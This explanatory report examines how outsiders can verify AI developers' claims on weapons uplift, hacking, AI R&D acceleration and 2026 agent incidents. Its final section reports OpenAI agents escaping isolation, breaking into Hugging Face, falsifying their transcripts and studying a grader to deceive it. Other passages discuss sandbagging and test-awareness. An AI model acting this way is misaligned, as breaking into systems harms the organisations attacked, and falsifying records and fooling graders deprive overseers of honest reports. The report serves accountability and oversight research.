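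The reviewers' main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological verdict, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. The same gap is easy to miss in the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), which names Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. But METR (2026) looked at whether the model would speed up AI research, and states that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", so its involvement does not mean that outsiders checked every claim about the model.

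SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, has tried something closer to verification. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes its work as a move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands harmful capabilities. When SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, it had more than the published text to work from. The LessWrong reviewers cite this as an arrangement in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind the verdict, asks the company follow-up questions and then draws public conclusions, and they want the same for every major release.

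This kind of review could catch a score the developer copied wrongly, or an alarming expert opinion left out of the summary. The reviewer could also say that a test was badly designed, but could not provide the results of a better one.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders could have repeated this expensive work, so assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results. OpenAI changed its process in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it declined others. Readers may see less of such disagreements in other cases, because OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get its written approval before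 they publish.

### The novices in the laboratory

The claim about CB-1 is about what people with little training could do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test. It reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, some with access to language models and others with only the internet. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. To make it hard to pick a favourable analysis afterwards, the team registered the trial in advance, fixed its statistical plan before learning who had been in which group, and had independent judges decide who succeeded.

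Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups were nearly equal in size, and these percentages correspond to four people with models and five without, which is too small a difference to show that the models made people worse. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for the success rate with a model, from about a fifth of the rate without one to nearly three times that rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled a small success rate.

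In an analysis after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical individual task, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no benefit. Small gains can still compound. If a model made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent steps, it would make them about 2.7 times as likely to succeed at all three. Such an effect would matter if many people tried, and the main result of the trial could easily have missed it.

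The trial is also weak evidence about newer models. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models the novices used, and Anthropic's experts found Mythos 5.1 a strong research partner. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, the results cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's "yes" on CB-1. A repeat would also need more participants, because so few people finished the sequence.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on versions of the models that answer any request, and to score how much the help would be worth to an expert and to a novice. This substitute for a laboratory trial takes far less time, but the specialists may misjudge how useful the help is to novices, who can't fill the gaps in an explanation that a specialist fills without noticing.

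Real attempts at misuse would be better evidence, but the developer holds the records. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The word "could" matters because legitimate research on a disease may look much the same. Because these users were scientists, we could not infer from a trial with novices how much Claude helped them.

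### Nuclear knowledge

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, has worked with Anthropic to test the company's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A private company would struggle to do this alone, because whoever grades a model's answer about a warhead has to know the correct answer. If that answer is classified, most of the company's staff are not allowed to see it.

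Publishing a test of a model's weapons knowledge would defeat the test's purpose. The answer key would be dangerous, and the questions could show which details matter. Even a detailed table of scores could help a foreign weapons programme. If its scientists learned that a model answered nine out of ten questions on a topic correctly, they would know to trust it on that topic.

A university researcher cannot repeat the test, and a critic cannot judge whether the questions were too easy. The public can learn that the agency took part and read any summary that the agency and the company agree to release. The agency's test is still better than a developer's test of itself, because the agency has strong reasons to look for dangerous answers and much of the knowledge needed to recognise them. A second government with its own nuclear expertise could in principle run a separate test, but the public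 would have to trust both governments without seeing either one's evidence.

### Cyber attack

Hacking is much easier to test. A computer can record whether the model reached the target, and testers can reset a simulated network and run the same attack again without harming anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. These figures come from outside the company and include the number of attempts, so readers can judge how much they support. Even one complete attack would show that the model can do it under those conditions, so three leave little doubt. The improvement is less certain, because if the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time.

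Outsiders without special access could not easily repeat the test, because they would need the same network and the same version of the model. Another government institute could repeat it without classified information or a laboratory. By contrast, Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. The card includes test results, on which the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1, but to check the verdict a reader would also need to know what Anthropic would have accepted as an indication.

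*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that offensive hacking is not among the four threats the company's risk report covers. Anthropic therefore makes its fullest argument about biological and chemical weapons, where outsiders can check least, and readers have to piece together its case on hacking from system cards.

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber attack, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI made this decision itself, so it is a different sort of evidence from the British institute's counts. An admission of danger is normally stronger evidence than a reassurance, but less so for hacking, because the same skills help defenders find flaws in their own software and the admission can also advertise the model. A claim that a model could help with nerve agents would be much less useful as advertising.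 AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026, so the evidence that such models can be dangerous no longer comes only from simulations and companies' own judgments.

### Standards for reporting the tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI sorted the biological tests in developers' model reports by type. Multiple-choice quizzes and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI, outsiders could clearly interpret only these results, because they could usually look at example questions. For the other tests, the reports gave too little information to work out what a score meant.

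McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist to fix this. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can follow it when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the report.

A hypothetical developer that says it "found no meaningful uplift" could make that claim informative without publishing any dangerous questions. It could report that its model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, that specialists without the model averaged 45, and that the developer had decided beforehand to treat a score of 50 as a warning. It could also report how many attempts the model got and whether its safeguards were switched off. Readers could then disagree with the choice of 50, or point out that a model with its safeguards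 on might have scored 40 only because it refused to answer the other questions.

The first version of the checklist covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it would not apply to the expert panels that decided the CB-2 question for Mythos 5.1. Completing all 28 items also doesn't show that a developer's figures are correct or that it ran the test well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers wrote the reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows where they fell short of it but not whether developers would follow it if asked. The paper argues for publishing more details because several developers already share many of them with government institutes and other selected bodies, and a wider range of experts might find flaws in the methods.

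AEF-1, a standard for outside testers that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The answers can reveal limits of a test that a score would hide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio had used AEF-1 to disclose the conditions of its test of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, while AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four days. An alarming finding from a short test still stands, but if the test finds nothing, the tester may have run out of time.

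### Two limits of any test

Even with better reporting, outsiders would not know how far a result carries over to the real world. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific setting of a test. A test may overstate the danger because its simulated network lacks the staff who would notice a real intruder, or understate it because a tester has a few days to try different prompts and tools, while a real attacker may have months. The contrast between expert-level quiz scores and the novices' laboratory results suggests that biology tests have the same problem. A test of a model's knowledge can't measure whether a person has the skill, patience or equipment to use that knowledge.

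The other limit is that a model may notice the test and behave differently. It might deliberately perform badly on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be more aware of tests than it believes.

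Sandbagging casts more doubt on low scores than on successes. A model can hide a skill, but it can't fake a successful break-in that the tester's own computer records. The British institute's 3 successes in 10 would therefore stand even if the model had recognised the simulation, although the true rate could be higher. A verdict such as "not CB-2" is more vulnerable, because it depends on weaknesses that testers saw.

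Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI has given some outside assessors access to this text. But a model that can control what it writes there could leave out signs of sandbagging. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. The weapons tests had a more ordinary problem, as a version of the model without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but an outsider would need the transcripts to check this.

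## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, public and private

Outsiders usually see only one version of a risk report. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 report and gave the private one to METR, the non-profit that had tested some of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November, so readers can compare the two versions on one question.

The question was how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (AI R&D). If a model does much of the coding and experimenting, a better model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and speeds up the one after that. The extreme case, in which models build their successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

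Anthropic's policy therefore sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while its current models are still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic has a practical interest in whether it has crossed the threshold, because these precautions aren't due until it does.

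In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a survey of how staff used the models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research might speed up before AI fully automated it. In the August report, Anthropic lists an updated threshold for AI R&D automation among its policy changes.

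### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

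The exact wording of the private version is less certain than that of the public one, because Anthropic has not released the private version and Brinsa is a consultant writing secondhand. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the substance of the public claim at the time.

The public sentence was true by Anthropic's own best estimate, but it omitted that the estimate was right beside the threshold and that the company thought it might already be past it. A reader who learns only that a number lies between 1 and 2 might guess 1.5, and would probably conclude that the company was still some way from the threshold.

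In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence also left out a reason, given in the private text, to think the true figure was lower. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing by itself, since no method in use could detect a gap of 1.5%. But that imprecision is a reason to tell readers how uncertain the estimate was, and because the estimate was just below the threshold of 2, the uncertainty was the most important part of the answer.

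METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment included in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from her reading of METR's research and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had crossed the threshold. She was writing in November, after METR had seen data from newer models, so her view doesn't necessarily contradict METR's more cautious verdict on the July models.

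Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so the public can read these private estimates only because Anthropic let METR publish them. The company deserves some credit for that, but outsiders can't take this passage as a fair sample of the differences between the two versions, because Anthropic may have kept METR from describing larger ones.

The correction also came late. The public did not learn that the July models might have crossed the threshold until METR's review appeared, 83 days after Benzinga covered the public report on 14 August. In that time Anthropic finished training two more internal models, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives August to September for the first and September to October for the second.

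### What METR could see

METR published a second, larger piece of work on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people, which comes to about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

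The team saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, the amount of computing power it uses for training, staff numbers, internal surveys and the amount of code that staff and models produce. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely were the people at Anthropic who knew most about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work.

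This was much more than METR had expected, but it still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In a few cases the company withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic. It also relied on two well-informed employees, and an outsider who learns from the company how to read its data may pick up the company's blind spots. METR said its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident that its latest view would last.

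### How fast the models are improving

METR's two publications and the coverage of them contain several figures close to 2, and one much larger, that measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's private estimate in August of the speed-up from AI |
| 1.97 | The speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's indicators, as METR calculated it |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to earlier growth |
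| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 | The overall judgement of most of the METR team on the rate of improvement in October |
| About 12 | How much more productive Anthropic's staff thought the best internal model made them |

The benchmark figures use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score to compare models of different generations. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 and divided the second rate by the first. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

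A ratio like this is sensitive to the earlier rate, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example, if the normal rate was 13 points a year and Anthropic had fallen short of it for some years, the ratio of recent progress to the normal rate would be below 1.5, with the same recent progress.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Even the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, read loosely as a range of probabilities, leaves roughly a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2.

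Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and be a reason to doubt the doubling. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own series more.

Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card. The recent internal models helped raise it to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump. An outsider with only public data could not have found this out, however skilled they were at statistics.

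METR based its overall judgement on more than the benchmarks. Most of the project's staff concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Others disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Its conclusion is therefore more persuasive than it would be from people who had predicted the acceleration.

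Still, "well-specified tasks" are those that can be graded by a computer or with a marking guide. A model may get better at them much faster than at deciding which experiment is worth running. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, but it also saw reasons it might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

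A doubling in the pace of improvement would not by itself show that AI had caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

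This share matters for the threshold because METR's headline estimate compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while the public claim in August was about the effect of AI. Suppose the pace has doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen only to 1.2, so AI has made research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it.

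But Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. If it was making their research 20% faster, the pace without any AI would have been about 0.83 in the earlier period and 1.03 now, and the effect of AI would be about 1.9. So whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 2 could depend on how much Claude helped people in 2024, which is hard to reconstruct. A policy that ties precautions to this number needs to specify exactly what is being compared with what. It would also help to state whether the precautions apply when the range of estimates includes the threshold.

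The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of staff on Slack, the company's chat system. METR treated it as very loose evidence. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5, which at least suggests that they found the newer model more useful.

A twelvefold gain for individual staff can mean a much smaller gain for the company. A project might take ten days, with five spent writing code and five waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the writing 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so the overall speed-up is less than twofold. Staff may also overestimate their own gains, or use the time they save to try ideas that lead nowhere. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The extra experiments probably help, but not in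 proportion to their number.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR wrote, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but the redactions removed much of the analysis behind them, including work on what might stop progress from accelerating further. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its acceleration estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

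METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on silence, which can leave readers unsure whether anything is being withheld. Readers know that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but not which conclusion it supports. METR said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

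The redacted evidence is not necessarily more alarming than the published evidence. Thezvi reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could make in public. That may be right, since METR found the redacted material especially informative, but evidence can also be informative because it rules out extreme answers in both directions. METR also wrote that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

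Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Another expert cannot check whether the 80% is reasonable, or say whether she would have sided with the majority of the team or the dissenters. If METR misread an internal chart, only METR and Anthropic could notice.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same risk report, Anthropic's argument about misaligned models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the entire review as well as redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But they had relied solely on the internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to give away. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is,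 because an evaluator who sees more will have more that the company wants to remove.

### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

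This is convincing for some of the material. If Anthropic has found a way to train models with half the computing power, publishing the method would help every competitor, including the careless ones. A rival could learn where to look even from a chart showing which part of the process had improved most. A company that thinks progress is dangerously fast would contradict itself by publishing instructions for speeding it up.

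McCandlish's two reasons for redaction nearly always apply to the same details. A detail that would help a rival catch up is both a commercial secret and, in his view, a danger to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction, or whether Anthropic would have published something that was harmless to the public but damaging to the company. NDTV reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever, so it had commercial reasons for caution.

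His argument also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from every other qualified reader. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence. Thezvi goes further and wants Congress to subpoena it. Under either approach, the public would still rely on other people's judgement, but METR's would no longer be the only independent one.

The argument also does not explain the wording of the public report in August. "Just below 2, and plausibly above" contains no information about how to speed up research. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about 2 in November, so it evidently did not consider the number too dangerous to print. McCandlish's defence was about the causes of the speed-up rather than its size, and any risk that news of a doubling would push rivals to hurry, even without technical details, would have applied equally in November. The most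 natural reading is that Anthropic could have given the public its fuller estimate in August and chose a less informative sentence.

### What outsiders can calculate for themselves

Anthropic has published some figures on its own initiative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index the company released in September. The index runs from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI does everything without supervision). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of measured work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, and Anthropic reported no area at AL5.

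Outsiders cannot convert these figures directly into a speed-up. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and outsiders don't know how much time it saved there.

Forecasts from the index also depend heavily on the assumed growth pattern. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate would reach 100% by around November 2026, but a share cannot keep growing that way. Thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is possible, but the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

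The same release contains figures on monitoring, one of the precautions tied to the threshold. Anthropic said that it had analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, and that its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Outsiders can follow this rate over time if Anthropic keeps publishing it. But a fall could mean that the agents were behaving better or that the monitor was catching less. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many harmful decisions got through, and Anthropic may not know that either.

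McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its scaling policy. The report would be most useful if it listed scores for every model, including unreleased ones, with the date each became available to most employees. Anyone could then redraw METR's trend, start it from a different month, or leave out a model to see whether the doubling still appeared. They would still have to trust Anthropic's scores, and the scores could not show how much of the acceleration was due to AI. To measure that, outsiders would need some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, or a company willing to run the same research project with and without its models and publish both results.

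## Incidents with AI agents in 2026 and who made them public

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) got into other organisations' systems without permission. A developer's account of its own research is hard to check, but a break-in also leaves records with the victim. Outsiders can use these incidents to test whether voluntary disclosure is complete, because in some cases someone other than the developer could have told the public first.

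| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20 July, but it had already noticed the attack | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents communicated with each other and reached the internet without permission | From May | Late May, at team level | – | August | OpenAI |
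| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By July | – | July | Anthropic |
| An incident with Google's AI | – | – | – | When a newspaper reported it | The newspaper, then Google |
| OpenAI's models accessed Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | 10 September | By mid-November | – |

A dash means that the accounts discussed here do not give that detail. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

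Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing its three breaches itself. But it did so about three months after the first one, and only after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to such incidents. Google confirmed its incident after a newspaper had reported it, so it is unclear whether Google would otherwise have disclosed it.

A late disclosure can mean that the developer was slow to notice an incident or slow to report it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, then told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. In the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI notified the Australian government at least 72 days after the event. If OpenAI discovered the event on 9 September, its monitoring was poor but it reported promptly, whereas if it knew in June, it withheld the information from the government for more than two months. The table cannot include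 incidents that the developer did not disclose and no victim noticed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it did not know who was responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not determine from them which company's model had been used.

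OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure it. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They then used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they took private code and data. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI might never have published a system card about it.

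In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described the signs it had missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a running test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders shut down the service and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

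On 17 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the attackers, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as a story of missed warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier. It wrote that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, but only OpenAI can say who saw each alert and how they interpreted it.

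OpenAI might have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement. On 19 July its own monitoring raised an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. By then the attack had been public for four days, and staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it does when no victim has made an attack public.

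### What the outside investigators could see

On the day OpenAI published its 37-page report, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the same event (Fortune, 2026). For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt is a Redwood researcher who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack.

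OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about how the agents had behaved. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done to security, or how well the company responded. The timeline of missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account.

The company could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about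 drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did, and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators compared these with a separate record, the messages the agents had left for one another. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching transcript for only three of those.

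OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. When they took another 100 random messages, they could trace 99 to an agent in the new set.

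The investigators learned only during the extra visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The two-day investigation that OpenAI originally planned would have missed this. This does not mean anyone hid anything, since OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened. But an outsider who had accepted the first batch would have described a minority of the attack as though it were the whole. The check also would not reveal agents that never used that message board.

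### About 700 agents, and what they were after

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and occasionally that it might be unethical. One agent declined to take part. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

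Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI was not using a grader that checked transcripts, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

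The investigators did not examine how this behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They found only small, obvious falsifications in the transcripts but could not rule out subtler ones. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

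The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had deceived them but were not confident they would have noticed. Their count of participants is probably quite reliable because the underlying records support it, but their account of the agents' reasoning depends more on a model's choice of excerpts.

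### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No total | About 700, of about 1,200 on the message board |
| Why attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the grader worked |
| Did agents alter the records of their actions? | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries |
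| How many leaked Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | 14 | Two that worked |
| What happened before and after the attack? | A detailed account from April to late July | Mostly outside the scope |

The disagreement about motive matters because looking up an answer is ordinary cheating, while studying a grader in order to deceive it is an attack on supervision. OpenAI's explanation makes the incident sound more like ordinary cheating. Hugging Face's early account was similar, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in the company's datasets. But agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them, so the investigators' explanation seems better. The two explanations differ partly in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the grader, and some agents may well have hoped to find solutions.

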